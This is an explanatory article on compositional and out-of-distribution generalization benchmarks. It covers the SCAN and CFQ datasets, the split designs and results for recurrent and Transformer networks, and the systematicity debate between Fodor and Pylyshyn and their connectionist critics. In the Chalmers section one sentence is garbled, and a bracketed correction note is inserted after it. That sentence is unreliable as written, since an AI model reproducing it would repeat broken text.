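# Compositional and out-of-distribution generalization benchmarks: SCAN, CFQ and the limits of narrow systems

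## Training data, test data and new combinations of known parts

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts when each part has already occurred in training. People do this easily. Someone who learns a made-up verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". Researchers test neural networks for this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with an agreed way of scoring. Two of the best known are SCAN, where a network translates short commands into sequences of actions, and CFQ, where it translates questions into database queries.

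The "dax" example comes from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018), the paper that introduced SCAN. Their best network got 99.8% of the test commands right when commands were split randomly between training and test. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best result was 20.8%, even though both tests used the same words and grammar.

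### Fitting a model and testing it

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a program feeds it an input from the training set, compares the output with the correct answer, and works out how a small change in each weight would change the error. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Lake and Baroni repeated this 100,000 times for each network. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the benchmark's own training set.

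A low error on the training set is weak evidence that a network will do well on new examples, because a network with enough weights can memorize the answers. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as a test set. This division is called a split. The most common kind is a random split, in which researchers shuffle all the examples, train on 80% and test on the remaining 20%.

When examples are split at random, the training and test sets come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same proportions of each kind of example. The model's error rate on the test set therefore estimates how likely it is to get a new example from that distribution wrong, and the estimate becomes more precise as the test set grows. Data from the training distribution is called in-distribution, and a random split measures only in-distribution performance. The estimate no longer applies if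 the model is later used on data from a different distribution.

With data from a grammar, a random split is also a fairly easy test. A toy language with 20 verbs and 20 adverbs has 400 two-word commands. If a random split holds back 80 of them, each verb still appears in training with about 16 of the 20 adverbs. Every test command is new, but the training data includes many commands that share its verb or its adverb. A network could answer correctly because it has learned what the verb and the adverb each contribute, or because it can piece together an answer from similar commands, and its score would be the same in both cases.

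### Three kinds of distribution shift

Inputs are out-of-distribution when their source or proportions differ from those of the training data. This difference is called a distribution shift. It is a particular worry for narrow systems, which are models trained for one task on one body of data, such as a bird classifier or a speech recogniser.

The inputs can change while the task stays the same. For example, a bird classifier trained on pictures from one make of camera may have to classify pictures from another, with different colours and more blur, or a speech recogniser trained on newsreaders may get a caller with a strong Glasgow accent. In the usual notation, with x for the input and y for the right answer, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. Such a change can badly hurt performance if the model relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

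The proportions of the classes can also change, so that p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the training photographs come from summer, when swallows are common, and the classifier is still in use in January, when the swallows have left and finches are common at the feeder. A finch looks much as it did in summer, but the classifier has learned to favour "swallow" in doubtful cases, which now makes it less accurate.

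Known parts can also appear in new combinations. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, give the example of a model that has learned "red" and "car" separately and then has to deal with a red car. If every car in the training set was white or blue and every red thing was a piece of fruit, p(red) and p(car) can stay the same at test time while the probability of a red car rises from zero.

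Outside the laboratory, these changes usually happen together. For example, a speech recogniser used in a new country has to process new accents, word frequencies and phrases. SCAN and CFQ use artificial data to isolate the effect of new combinations. However, Sinha and colleagues warn that most datasets of this kind are synthetic and may miss the variety of real problems.

Unlike new cameras, new combinations also require the tester to assume that the parts and a rule for combining them already determine the correct answer. Without that assumption, the tester has no grounds for counting a model's answer as wrong when the pairing never occurred in training.

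### The principle of compositionality

For language, that assumption is the principle of compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes as its reference point the version in which a complex expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Anyone who knows "book", "thieves" and "steal", and how English combines nouns and verbs, can work out "book thieves steal" on first hearing.

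Natural languages don't obey the principle everywhere. Knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand "he kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. Critics also point to sentences whose meaning seems to change with the speaker's intentions or the setting, although no single word in them changes in the same way. A benchmark designer can avoid this dispute by inventing a small language whose rules have no exceptions.

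Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that the principle has no content without a theory of syntax and a theory of meaning. Without them, a person could treat each sentence as one indivisible part and list its meaning without violating the principle. And because the principle is about languages, it doesn't settle what makes a speaker or a model compositional. Hupkes and colleagues think this is one reason why many experiments have produced so little agreement.

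*From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells the philosopher Gareth Evans's test for telling two kinds of speaker apart. Their language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for joining them, and the other has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences. Nobody could tell them apart using those sentences alone, so the test introduces a new name in a single sentence, *Fz*, and checks whether the speaker can also understand *Gz* and *Hz*. The speaker who knows the rule can, while the one who memorised the list needs a new entry for each. The "dax" example has the same design.

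### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used considerations like these to argue against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple connected units. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* starts from the difference between knowing a language and having a phrase book. A traveller can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But a native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can always say that the girl loves John. This property is called systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. It applies to syntax and not vocabulary, since a person can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

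They hold that thought is systematic too, and that this needs an explanation. Classical theories explain it by treating thinking as the manipulation of structured symbols. If the thought that John loves the girl is an arrangement of separate symbols for John, loving and the girl, then a mind that can form it already has everything it needs to think that the girl loves John. In a connectionist network as they describe it, each thought has its own node, and a node has no parts. An engineer can build a network with nodes for both thoughts just as easily as one with a node for only one of them, so the architecture does not explain why every actual mind has both. They argue that it isn't enough to add that all brains happen to be systematic, because a theory must also identify the mechanism that makes them so. The only such mechanism they know of is a classical symbol system, and a network that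 implements one would be a theory of the mind's hardware, not a rival to the classical account of thinking.

Fodor and Pylyshyn demand an explanation of systematicity, which good behaviour alone cannot provide. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) illustrate this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* with a language of only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A lookup table with four entries handles the language perfectly, but if every speaker turns out to have exactly those four sentences, the table doesn't explain why. A perfect benchmark score would therefore not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, although a bad score is direct evidence that the network tested is not systematic.

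The main connectionist reply is that Fodor and Pylyshyn overlook how most networks represent things. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, first shows that their argument proves too much. Everyone in the debate accepts that a network can implement a Turing machine, and therefore a classical symbol system. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument makes no exception for such networks, so it would rule them out too. Since that result is absurd, the argument must contain a faulty step.

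Chalmers objects to the choice of example, a localist network, which has one node per concept. Most connectionists use distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. The pattern for "John" can then differ depending on whether John loves or is loved, so it carries some information about the sentence's structure even though there is no fixed symbol for John.

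This seems to me-free logic enough to defeat the claim that networks cannot do it unless they copy a symbol system.

[Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled and should read: "The reply is enough to defeat the claim that networks cannot be systematic unless they copy a symbol system."]

It does less to show that any given network will be systematic. Chalmers grants that distributed representations allow compositional structure but do not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism notes that a programmer can write symbolic rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John", so classical systems also need further assumptions to guarantee systematicity. The same entry describes a stricter standard that an experimenter can measure, the philosopher Robert Hadley's strong systematicity, which requires a network to handle "Mary loves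 John" even if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in training.

### The networks under test

Most of the experiments use sequence-to-sequence models, which are networks that read one sequence of symbols and write another. In the version Lake and Baroni trained, an encoder reads the command word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns that list into actions, one at a time.

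Both halves were recurrent networks, which carry a running summary, called the hidden state, from each word to the next. Simple recurrent networks tend to lose information about early words. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds a memory cell with learned gates that control how much old content to keep, how much new content to write and how much to pass on.

Attention loosens the bottleneck further. Instead of relying on one summary, the decoder can look back at every input position and take a weighted average of what it finds, with new weights at each step. The Transformer, which dates from 2017, drops the running summary altogether and moves information between positions by attention alone. From each position it computes three vectors. Russin and colleagues explain the query as a request for information (which noun is this verb's object?), the key as a notice of what a position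 has to offer, and the value as the content that travels if the two match. In symbols:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key, d is the dimension of those vectors, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The network learns how to compute the queries and keys during training, and the formula contains no explicit representation of nouns, verbs or rules of combination.

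A pretrained model has first learned from a large, general body of text, images or audio. Language models usually learn to predict the next word during this stage. Pretraining makes benchmark results harder to interpret, because a combination missing from the benchmark's training set may have occurred in the pretraining text.

Outputs are normally scored by exact match, which means an output counts as correct only if all of it is correct. A network that got each symbol right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 82% of 20-symbol outputs fully right and about 61% of 50-symbol outputs. We should therefore expect scores to fall somewhat as outputs get longer, even if the network makes the same kind of error at every length.

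### The model, the data or the test

A recent exchange shows how hard it can be to explain a failure. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard Transformer on many small invented languages. Each training item contained a few example phrases with their meanings, shown as rows of coloured circles, and a new phrase to interpret. On the final test, 25 people reached 80.7% exact match and the most systematic training run reached 100%. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

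Goodale and Mascarenhas then took a variant that the original paper had reported as perfectly systematic, kept the example phrases and changed the phrase to interpret. Of 100 randomly generated phrases, the model interpreted 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours and 25 under none. It could learn a rule for repeating a circle between two and eight times, the range in its training data, but not once or nine times. When they retrained the model without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn rules of that length. They did not test people on the new phrases, though they strongly suspect that people would cope.

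When a model fails on new combinations of known parts, the cause could be the model, its data or the test. The model may be at fault because nothing in a Transformer forces a rule learned for eight repetitions to hold for nine, and the remedy would be another architecture. The data may be at fault because the 2023 success came from changing what an ordinary Transformer trained on, and the failures closely follow the limits of that training. In that case, the remedy would be other training examples. The test may be at fault because results on a handful of phrases suggested perfect systematicity, while results on a hundred from the same grammar did not, and the remedy would be a better benchmark.

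## The SCAN test of translating commands into actions

SCAN, short for "Simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks", is a language small enough to write out in full. Lake and Baroni made it by cutting down the CommAI collection. The network translates each command into a string of action names, and a program compares this with the correct string. The correct answer to "jump left", for example, is LTURN JUMP. The test does not simulate a room or a robot.

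### The grammar and a worked example

The 13 input words are the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump", the special verb "turn", and "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The six output actions are WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

The grammar puts the words together in layers. At the bottom are phrases for a single manoeuvre. An ordinary verb can stand alone ("jump"), take a direction ("jump left"), or take a direction with "opposite" or "around" ("jump around left"). "Turn" works the same way except that it always needs a direction. That gives 34 phrases. Each can stay as it is or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. A full command is one of those 102 phrases, or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is

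102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910.

The grammar has no recursion, meaning that no rule can apply again to its own output. In English, "walk and run and jump and look" can go on for ever. In SCAN a command has room for one "and" or "after", and no command is longer than nine words. Each has exactly one correct action sequence, which a short list of interpretation rules determines. Take "jump around left twice and walk":

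1. The rule for "and" is to carry out the left-hand phrase and then the right-hand one. The output is therefore the actions for "jump around left twice", followed by the actions for "walk".
2. The rule for "twice" is to write out the actions of its phrase two times. Here the phrase is "jump around left".
3. The rule for "around left" is to turn left and perform the verb, four times over. "Jump around left" becomes LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP, which takes the agent through a full circle with a jump after each turn.
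4. "Walk" becomes WALK.

The full answer has 17 actions: LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP WALK. Under exact match, all 17 must be right.

"After" reverses the order of its two phrases, so "walk after jump around left twice" produces the same 17 actions as "jump around left twice and walk", ending with WALK. "Opposite" means turning twice before acting, so "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. "Turn" has no action of its own, so "turn around left" is just four LTURNs.

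### The random split and the length split

Lake and Baroni trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler variant of the LSTM. They varied whether the network used attention, whether it had one or two layers, the layer size (five values from 25 to 400 units), and the level of dropout (three values), a technique that switches off a random share of the units at each training step. They trained each of the 180 resulting configurations five times per experiment, starting from different random weights. For each experiment, they report the score of the configuration that did best on it, which biases the score upward because they chose the configuration after seeing the results. They also report the score of the configuration that did best overall, a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer and no attention.

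These were small 2018 networks trained from scratch, and their scores don't show what later systems can do. For comparison, *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% for a purpose-built model.

The random split had 16,728 training commands and 4,182 test commands. The best configuration on this split scored 99.8%, and the best configuration overall scored 99.7%. The task was not trivial, since every simple recurrent network without attention scored below 1.5%. The LSTM also worked with much less data, scoring about 5% after training on 1% of the commands, 54% after training on 2%, and 93% after training on 4%.

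The 93% is less surprising because nearly every SCAN command is a pair of phrases drawn from the same 102. A 2% sample has about 420 commands, or about 840 phrases, so each phrase appears roughly eight times. Usually only the pairing in a test command is new. In the full training set, for example, each half of the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" appears 83 times with other partners. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, suspect that the random split tests only what Hadley called weak systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of words that have each already occurred in the same position.

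For the length split, Lake and Baroni put all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions in the training set, and the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48, in the test set. The best configuration on this split, a GRU with attention and a single layer of 50 units, scored 20.8%. The configuration that did best across all their experiments scored 13.8%.

The second network succeeded only on commands close to its training data. Almost all of its successes were at the shortest output lengths in the test set, with a sharp drop between 25 and 26 actions. All were on commands of eight or nine words, the only commands that had produced 20 or more actions in training. The length limit removes from the training set every command of the form "jump around left thrice", which has only four words but needs 24 actions.

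Lake and Baroni tested two ways the decoder might have caused the errors. It picks one action at a time, so it could miss a complete sequence to which the network assigns a higher probability. But in almost every case, the network gave its own wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. The decoder could also stop too soon, so they supplied the correct length and prevented it from stopping earlier. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for the configuration that was best on this split, but only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the one that was best overall.

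Stopping too soon therefore explained much of one network's failure but little of the other's. Even when the better network was given the output length, its accuracy fell from 95.76% on outputs of 24 actions to 22.8% on outputs of 48. Exact-match scoring lowers accuracy on longer outputs, but if errors were independent, doubling the length would only square the success rate, to about 92%, so something else goes wrong as the sequences grow.

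The split is still hard for some much larger models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two pretrained language models further on SCAN, and the models scored between 12% and 23% on the split.

### "Turn left" and "jump"

The third experiment is the closest to the "dax" example. Lake and Baroni trained networks on "jump" as a one-word command and on every command that does not contain "jump". They tested the networks on all the longer commands that contain "jump", such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". To make sure that the networks learned the word, they made "jump" about 10% of training presentations. They did the same with "turn left".

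The best score was 90.3% for "turn left" and 1.2% for "jump". The best overall configuration scored 90.0% and 0.08%.

The difference comes from the outputs. Holding back "turn left" removes only commands that contain that exact phrase. "Walk left", "jump around left" and "turn opposite left" all stay in the training set, and their answers all contain LTURN, so the decoder gets a lot of practice writing LTURN before and after other actions. JUMP, by contrast, occurs in only one training answer, where it is the only action. A network could learn from this that JUMP never follows another action, and nothing in the training data would contradict that. In a typical run, the best overall network got only two of the "jump" commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice", and JUMP comes first in both.

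In a typical run, the network made 45 errors on the "turn left" test, all on commands that join another phrase to plain "turn left" (22 cases) or "turn left thrice" (23). It got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. It is hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second. A network can evidently score 90% without learning a rule for "turn left".

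Lake and Baroni also measured how similarly the network represented different commands, using the cosine between the encoder's final hidden states. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, and "turn right" was almost as close. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not help with "jump twice".

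One isolated example may be too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had worked out the rule for "twice" would need to discover only once that "jump" is a verb, so its score should rise all at once rather than gradually.

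Lake and Baroni raise the objection that these results may simply reflect a mismatch between training and test data, since statistical learning works when both come from the same distribution. They reply that whether the two sets differ depends on how the learner represents them. For a learner with the rule "to do x twice, do x and then do x", "jump" is one more value of x, so the test commands are much like the training commands, and the two sets differ greatly only in word frequencies.

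The argument depends on people passing the test, and in 2018 that was still a guess. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) tested it with a made-up language in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. One word, like "jump" in SCAN, appeared only by itself during study and then in every test item. After two demonstrations of each operation, people got 84.3% of the new instructions right, and 76.0% when they had to combine operations. The recurrent networks from the SCAN experiments, trained on the same 14 study items, never got above 2.5%.

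That comparison is uneven, because the adults had decades of experience with language and the networks had 14 examples. A second experiment suggests what that experience contributes. People were told that "dax" means a red circle and had only red and blue to choose from, and 18 of 22 took "zup" to mean one blue circle. People assume that a new word is the same kind of thing as the old ones but has a different meaning, which the networks failed to assume about "jump".

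### "Around right": familiar words in a new pairing

If the network fails on "jump" because it never learns what kind of word that is, the jump split may measure word learning more than composition. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) makes this point and introduces new splits to avoid this problem. The network has seen every word in the test commands many times in many contexts, and only the pairing is new. The experiments used the best overall LSTM from the original experiments.

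In the main split, the training set contains commands such as "walk right" and "walk around left", but no verb with "around right". The symmetry between "left" and "right", which holds everywhere else in the language, is enough to infer the missing phrase, but the network scored 2.46%. When Loula and colleagues held back only "jump around right" and kept "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right" in the training set, the same network scored 98.43%.

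| Phrases missing from training | Test commands | Accuracy (2018 LSTM) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "jump around right" only | 1,173 | 98.43% |
| any verb + "opposite right" | 4,476 | 47.62% |
| any verb + "right" | 4,476 | 23.49% |
| any verb + "around right" | 4,476 | 2.46% |

In the middle two rows, plain "right" turned out harder than "opposite right", though Loula and colleagues had expected it to be easier because it is shorter and simpler. Intuition is evidently a poor guide to how hard a split will be. The "opposite right" score also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 18 points. Later researchers made further SCAN splits, called MCD splits, using a numerical measure of how new the combinations are.

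Once the network had seen "around right" with just one other verb, it could apply the phrase almost perfectly to "jump". So it can transfer a whole phrase from one verb to another, but it can't build the phrase from "around" and "right". Even the transfer took many examples, with accuracy at about 70% after 64 commands containing the phrase and peaking at 512 commands. The errors were inconsistent here too. The network translated "jump right after walk around right" correctly, but for "walk around right" alone it replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn.

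A different architecture scored better but made the same kind of errors. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes an experiment by Dessì and Baroni with a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words together through a sliding window instead of keeping a running summary. It scored 69.2% on the jump split and 56.7% on "around right". It got "jump left after walk" right and "jump left after run" wrong, although no SCAN rule distinguishes the two commands. This contradicted Dessì and Baroni's first guess that the network had learned some of the rules and not others.

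### The "daxy" test and a dispute over training

To see whether the problem extended beyond SCAN, Lake and Baroni trained an LSTM with attention to translate 10,000 short English sentences into French. They added 1,000 copies of one sentence with an invented adjective, "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste"). They tested the network on eight new sentences, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", and it translated one correctly, "he is daxy". With "tired", which occurred in 80 different constructions in the training data, it translated all eight correctly.

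Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, repeated the experiments with a different training procedure. Lake and Baroni had updated the weights after every example and stopped after a fixed 100,000 steps. Bastings and colleagues updated the weights after batches of 32 examples, and set aside a tenth of the training data to decide when to stop, because a network that trains for too long can get worse at new examples. Their GRU with attention translated 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences correctly from English to French, and 54.2% in the other direction.

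So the one-in-eight result depended a good deal on how the network was trained, and was not a fixed limit of recurrent networks. The test is also very small, with only eight sentences. The same GRU scored 62.5% on "tired", lower than on the word it had seen in only one sentence, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Bastings and colleagues attribute part of their improvement to attention. They believed the original experiment had lacked it, but Lake and Baroni's published paper describes a network with attention.

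The new procedure made less difference on SCAN itself. The best score on the jump split rose from 1.2% to 12.5%, and the best score on the length split stayed below 20%. Adding one extra "jump" command to the training set raised the GRU's score from 12.5% to 58.2%, a much steeper rise than Lake and Baroni had found.

### Whether a network can pass SCAN without composing

Bastings and colleagues' more lasting criticism is that a network could score highly on SCAN with a simple method. Each phrase in a command corresponds to its own block of actions, and the blocks do not affect one another. A network could therefore work through the command in order, translating each phrase as it goes and counting repetitions for "twice" and "thrice". Only "after" requires a change of order, and it occurs at most once per command. The network never needs to check its earlier output, which a human translator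 does constantly.

They tested this by removing the connection that feeds the decoder its previous action. The decoder kept its hidden state, so it could still count. If SCAN doesn't require earlier outputs, removing the connection should not hurt performance. They also built a reversed task, NACS, in which the network reads the actions and writes a command. Earlier outputs matter in NACS because the same actions can have more than one correct command. JUMP WALK can be "jump and walk" or "walk after jump", so a network that has begun with "jump" must continue with "and", while one that has begun with "walk" must continue with "after".

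The table gives the accuracy of their GRU with attention, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Split | SCAN, intact | SCAN, cut | NACS, intact | NACS, cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 51.2 |
| Length | 18.1 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 2.0 |
| "Turn left" | 59.1 | 90.8 | 55.9 | 16.9 |
| "Jump" | 12.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the random split, removing the decoder's access to its earlier outputs made no difference to the SCAN score but halved the score on NACS, which uses the same language in reverse. On the "turn left" split it improved the score, probably because the decoder could no longer pick up accidental patterns in those outputs. A network can therefore score perfectly on SCAN yet be too limited for NACS. Vegner and colleagues still cite the result as a warning against inferring a model's internal structure from its behaviour.

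But the criticism doesn't account for the failures. After the cut, the GRU did no better on the length split and worse on "jump". A simple recurrent network with attention improved slightly on both, but only to 11.7% and 2.7% respectively. If simple word-by-word translation is enough for SCAN, then the 2018 networks failed to find even that strategy when the combinations were new.

Bastings and colleagues recommend NACS partly because they consider it closer to real tasks such as translation, but their own figures only modestly support this. In the English-to-French experiment, the same cut lowered the GRU's score by about two points, from 32.1 to 30.2 on BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference version. On the random split of NACS, the drop was almost fifty percentage points. The two scales are not directly comparable, but translating these short sentences seems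 to have depended on earlier outputs much less than NACS does.

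## The CFQ test and its measure of new combinations

Which network scores higher on SCAN can depend on the split. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) collected scores for many architectures in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. When the training set had no verb followed by plain "right", a Transformer trained from scratch scored 92.0% and an LSTM with attention 30.0%. When the missing phrase was "opposite right", the Transformer scored 3.0% and the LSTM 16.5%. Researchers had chosen by intuition what to hold out of training, and they had no way to tell which choice made the better test.

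In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to quantify how new the combinations in a test set are and to build splits that maximize this novelty. They call the method distribution-based compositionality assessment. It requires a record of every step used to build each example, so they also generated a dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ).

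### From a question to a database query

CFQ contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them. Each comes with a query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a public database of facts. The queries are in SPARQL, a standard language for searching databases of this kind. The network reads the question and has to write the query, a task known as semantic parsing. One of the questions is "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for two films. With Freebase's long property names shortened, the correct query is:

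```
SELECT count(*) WHERE {
  ?x0 directed M0 .
  ?x0 directed M1 .
  ?x0 edited M0 .
  ?x0 edited M1 .
  ?x0 has_gender male
}
```

Here ?x0 stands for an unknown person, and each line inside the braces is a clause that states a condition the person must meet. The query counts the people who meet all five conditions, and the answer is yes if there is at least one.

Bastings and colleagues argued that a network could pass SCAN by translating each phrase as it comes. That would not work here, because two verbs and two films make four clauses, so each verb and each film has to appear twice. The clauses are also in alphabetical order, so directing comes before editing in the query even though the question mentions editing first.

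About 45% of the questions in CFQ ask who or what, and the rest are yes/no questions, with "yes" and "no" almost equally common as answers. CFQ has 34,921 different query patterns if we ignore the particular names and properties. ComplexWebQuestions, the next most varied dataset in the comparison by Keysers and colleagues, has 2,474.

### How the generator builds an example

A program generates every question and its query from 443 rules. Keysers and colleagues kept the rules few, simple and independent of context, so the variety of the questions comes from combining rules. The question "Who directed [entity]?" shows how the four types of rule work together.

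- The 211 grammar rules produce the English. Starting from a symbol for a whole sentence, the program picks rules at random until only words and placeholders are left, in this case "who", "directed" and "[entity]". It then works back up from the words and builds a logical form, a formula for the meaning of the question. This one describes, roughly, a person who is the agent of an act of directing that the entity undergoes.
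- The 17 inference rules rewrite the logical form without changing the English. One of them removes the act of directing and links the director straight to the film.
- The 21 resolution rules turn the logical form into SPARQL. One writes the opening of the query, and others write a clause for each part of the formula. The finished query has two clauses, which require ?x0 to be a person and to have directed the entity.
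- The 194 knowledge rules supply facts that the other rules need, such as Freebase's own name for the relation between a director and a film.

The program records every rule it applies as a node in a graph. An arrow from rule A to rule B means the program could not have applied B before A. The program also puts the graphs into a standard form, so the same combination of rules looks the same in every example where it occurs.

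Because the grammar can generate infinitely many questions, Keysers and colleagues drew a large random sample, then selected questions from it to get the greatest variety of rule combinations, with about equal numbers at each level of complexity. They measured complexity by the number of rules applied and capped it to keep the questions fairly natural.

The last step, called grounding, replaces the placeholders with real names. The program runs the query on Freebase to find entities that satisfy it. If there are none, it discards the question as unnatural. Otherwise it picks one set at random. For a yes/no question, it also makes a version whose answer is no and keeps one of the two at random, so that the phrasing doesn't reveal the answer.

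Grounding removes many absurd questions, but some remain because of mistakes in Freebase, which lists 502 entities as both the spouse and the parent of somebody. Keysers and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 questions and found that three sounded odd and all 50 had the correct query.

### Atoms and compounds

In this method, an atom is one rule used to generate an example, and a compound is a combination of those rules that forms a piece of the example's graph. In a simplified case from Keysers and colleagues, a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then has to handle "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The names, verbs and question forms are equally common in both sets, but the second set combines them in new ways.

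In a good split, the atoms should be about as frequent in the test set as in the training set, so that a low score can't simply reflect unfamiliar rules. The compounds should be distributed as differently as possible between the two sets.

Counting compounds is awkward because small ones lie inside larger ones. If a pair of rules occurs only as part of one particular group of five, counting both the pair and the group counts the same thing twice. Keysers and colleagues therefore give each compound G in an example a weight:

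w(G) = max over occurrences of G of [1 − max over larger compounds G′ around that occurrence of P(G′ | G)]

P(G′ | G) is the share of G's occurrences in the whole dataset that lie inside G′. If the larger compound that most often surrounds G contains 60% of its occurrences, G gets a weight of 0.4. If it contains all of them, the weight is 0. When G occurs more than once in an example, the method uses the highest of its weights. There are too many compounds to use them all, so the method generates a large number of candidates and keeps those with the highest total weight.

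### The two divergences

Once each set has a list of frequencies, the method compares them with the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P, Q) = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

Here p_k is the frequency of item k in the training set and q_k its frequency in the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Each divergence is one minus the coefficient, with a different α:

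atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5

compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1

With α at 0.5, the training and test sets count equally. With α at 0.1, the exponent on the training frequency is so small that the frequency's size hardly matters, as long as it isn't zero. For example, 0.9^0.1 is 0.99 and 0.001^0.1 is 0.50, but 0^0.1 is 0.

Take a dataset with only two compounds, which make up 10% and 90% of the test set. If the training frequencies are the other way round, 90% and 10%, then

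C_0.1 = 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 ≈ 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847,

and the compound divergence is about 0.15. If the training set contains only the first compound, the second term vanishes and the divergence rises to about 0.87. The table adds two more cases and shows what the result would be with the α used for atoms.

| Training frequencies | Divergence with α = 0.1 (compounds) | Divergence with α = 0.5 (atoms) |
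| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 and 0.9 (same as test) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

When the second compound goes from very rare to absent, the compound measure doubles and the atom measure barely moves. The compound measure therefore depends far more on whether a compound occurred in training than on how often it did. It also treats the training and test sets differently. If the training set has both compounds, at 10% and 90%, and the test set has only the first, the divergence is just 0.21, because training on combinations that never appear in the test does little harm.

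At a compound divergence of 0.7, more than a quarter of the test set's compounds, by weight, also appear in training. If s is this share, the formula implies that C_0.1 can be at most s^0.9. A divergence of 0.7 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.3, so s must be at least 0.26.

### How the program builds MCD splits

The program that makes the splits starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to one or the other, keeping their sizes in the intended ratio. At each step it chooses the example that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets. Because this greedy algorithm considers only the next step, it can get stuck with a poor early choice. To reduce that risk, the program sometimes removes examples. Its first pick is random, so it can produce many different splits with the same divergences.

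A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split has the highest compound divergence the program can reach while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The highest value reached on CFQ is 0.7, according to Van Zee (2020) in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, a Google blog post with the same title as the paper. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 95,743 training questions and 11,968 test questions for one of the three CFQ splits. The program leaves out about half of the dataset because doing so makes a high divergence easier to reach.

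Keysers and colleagues also regenerated SCAN and recorded the rules used, which let them make MCD splits of SCAN and measure older splitting methods on both datasets. A pattern split puts all examples that share a pattern, ignoring names or verbs, on the same side of the train-test split.

| Split | Compound divergence, CFQ | Compound divergence, SCAN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.047 |
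| By input pattern | 0.005 | 0.240 |
| By output pattern | 0.008 | 0.221 |
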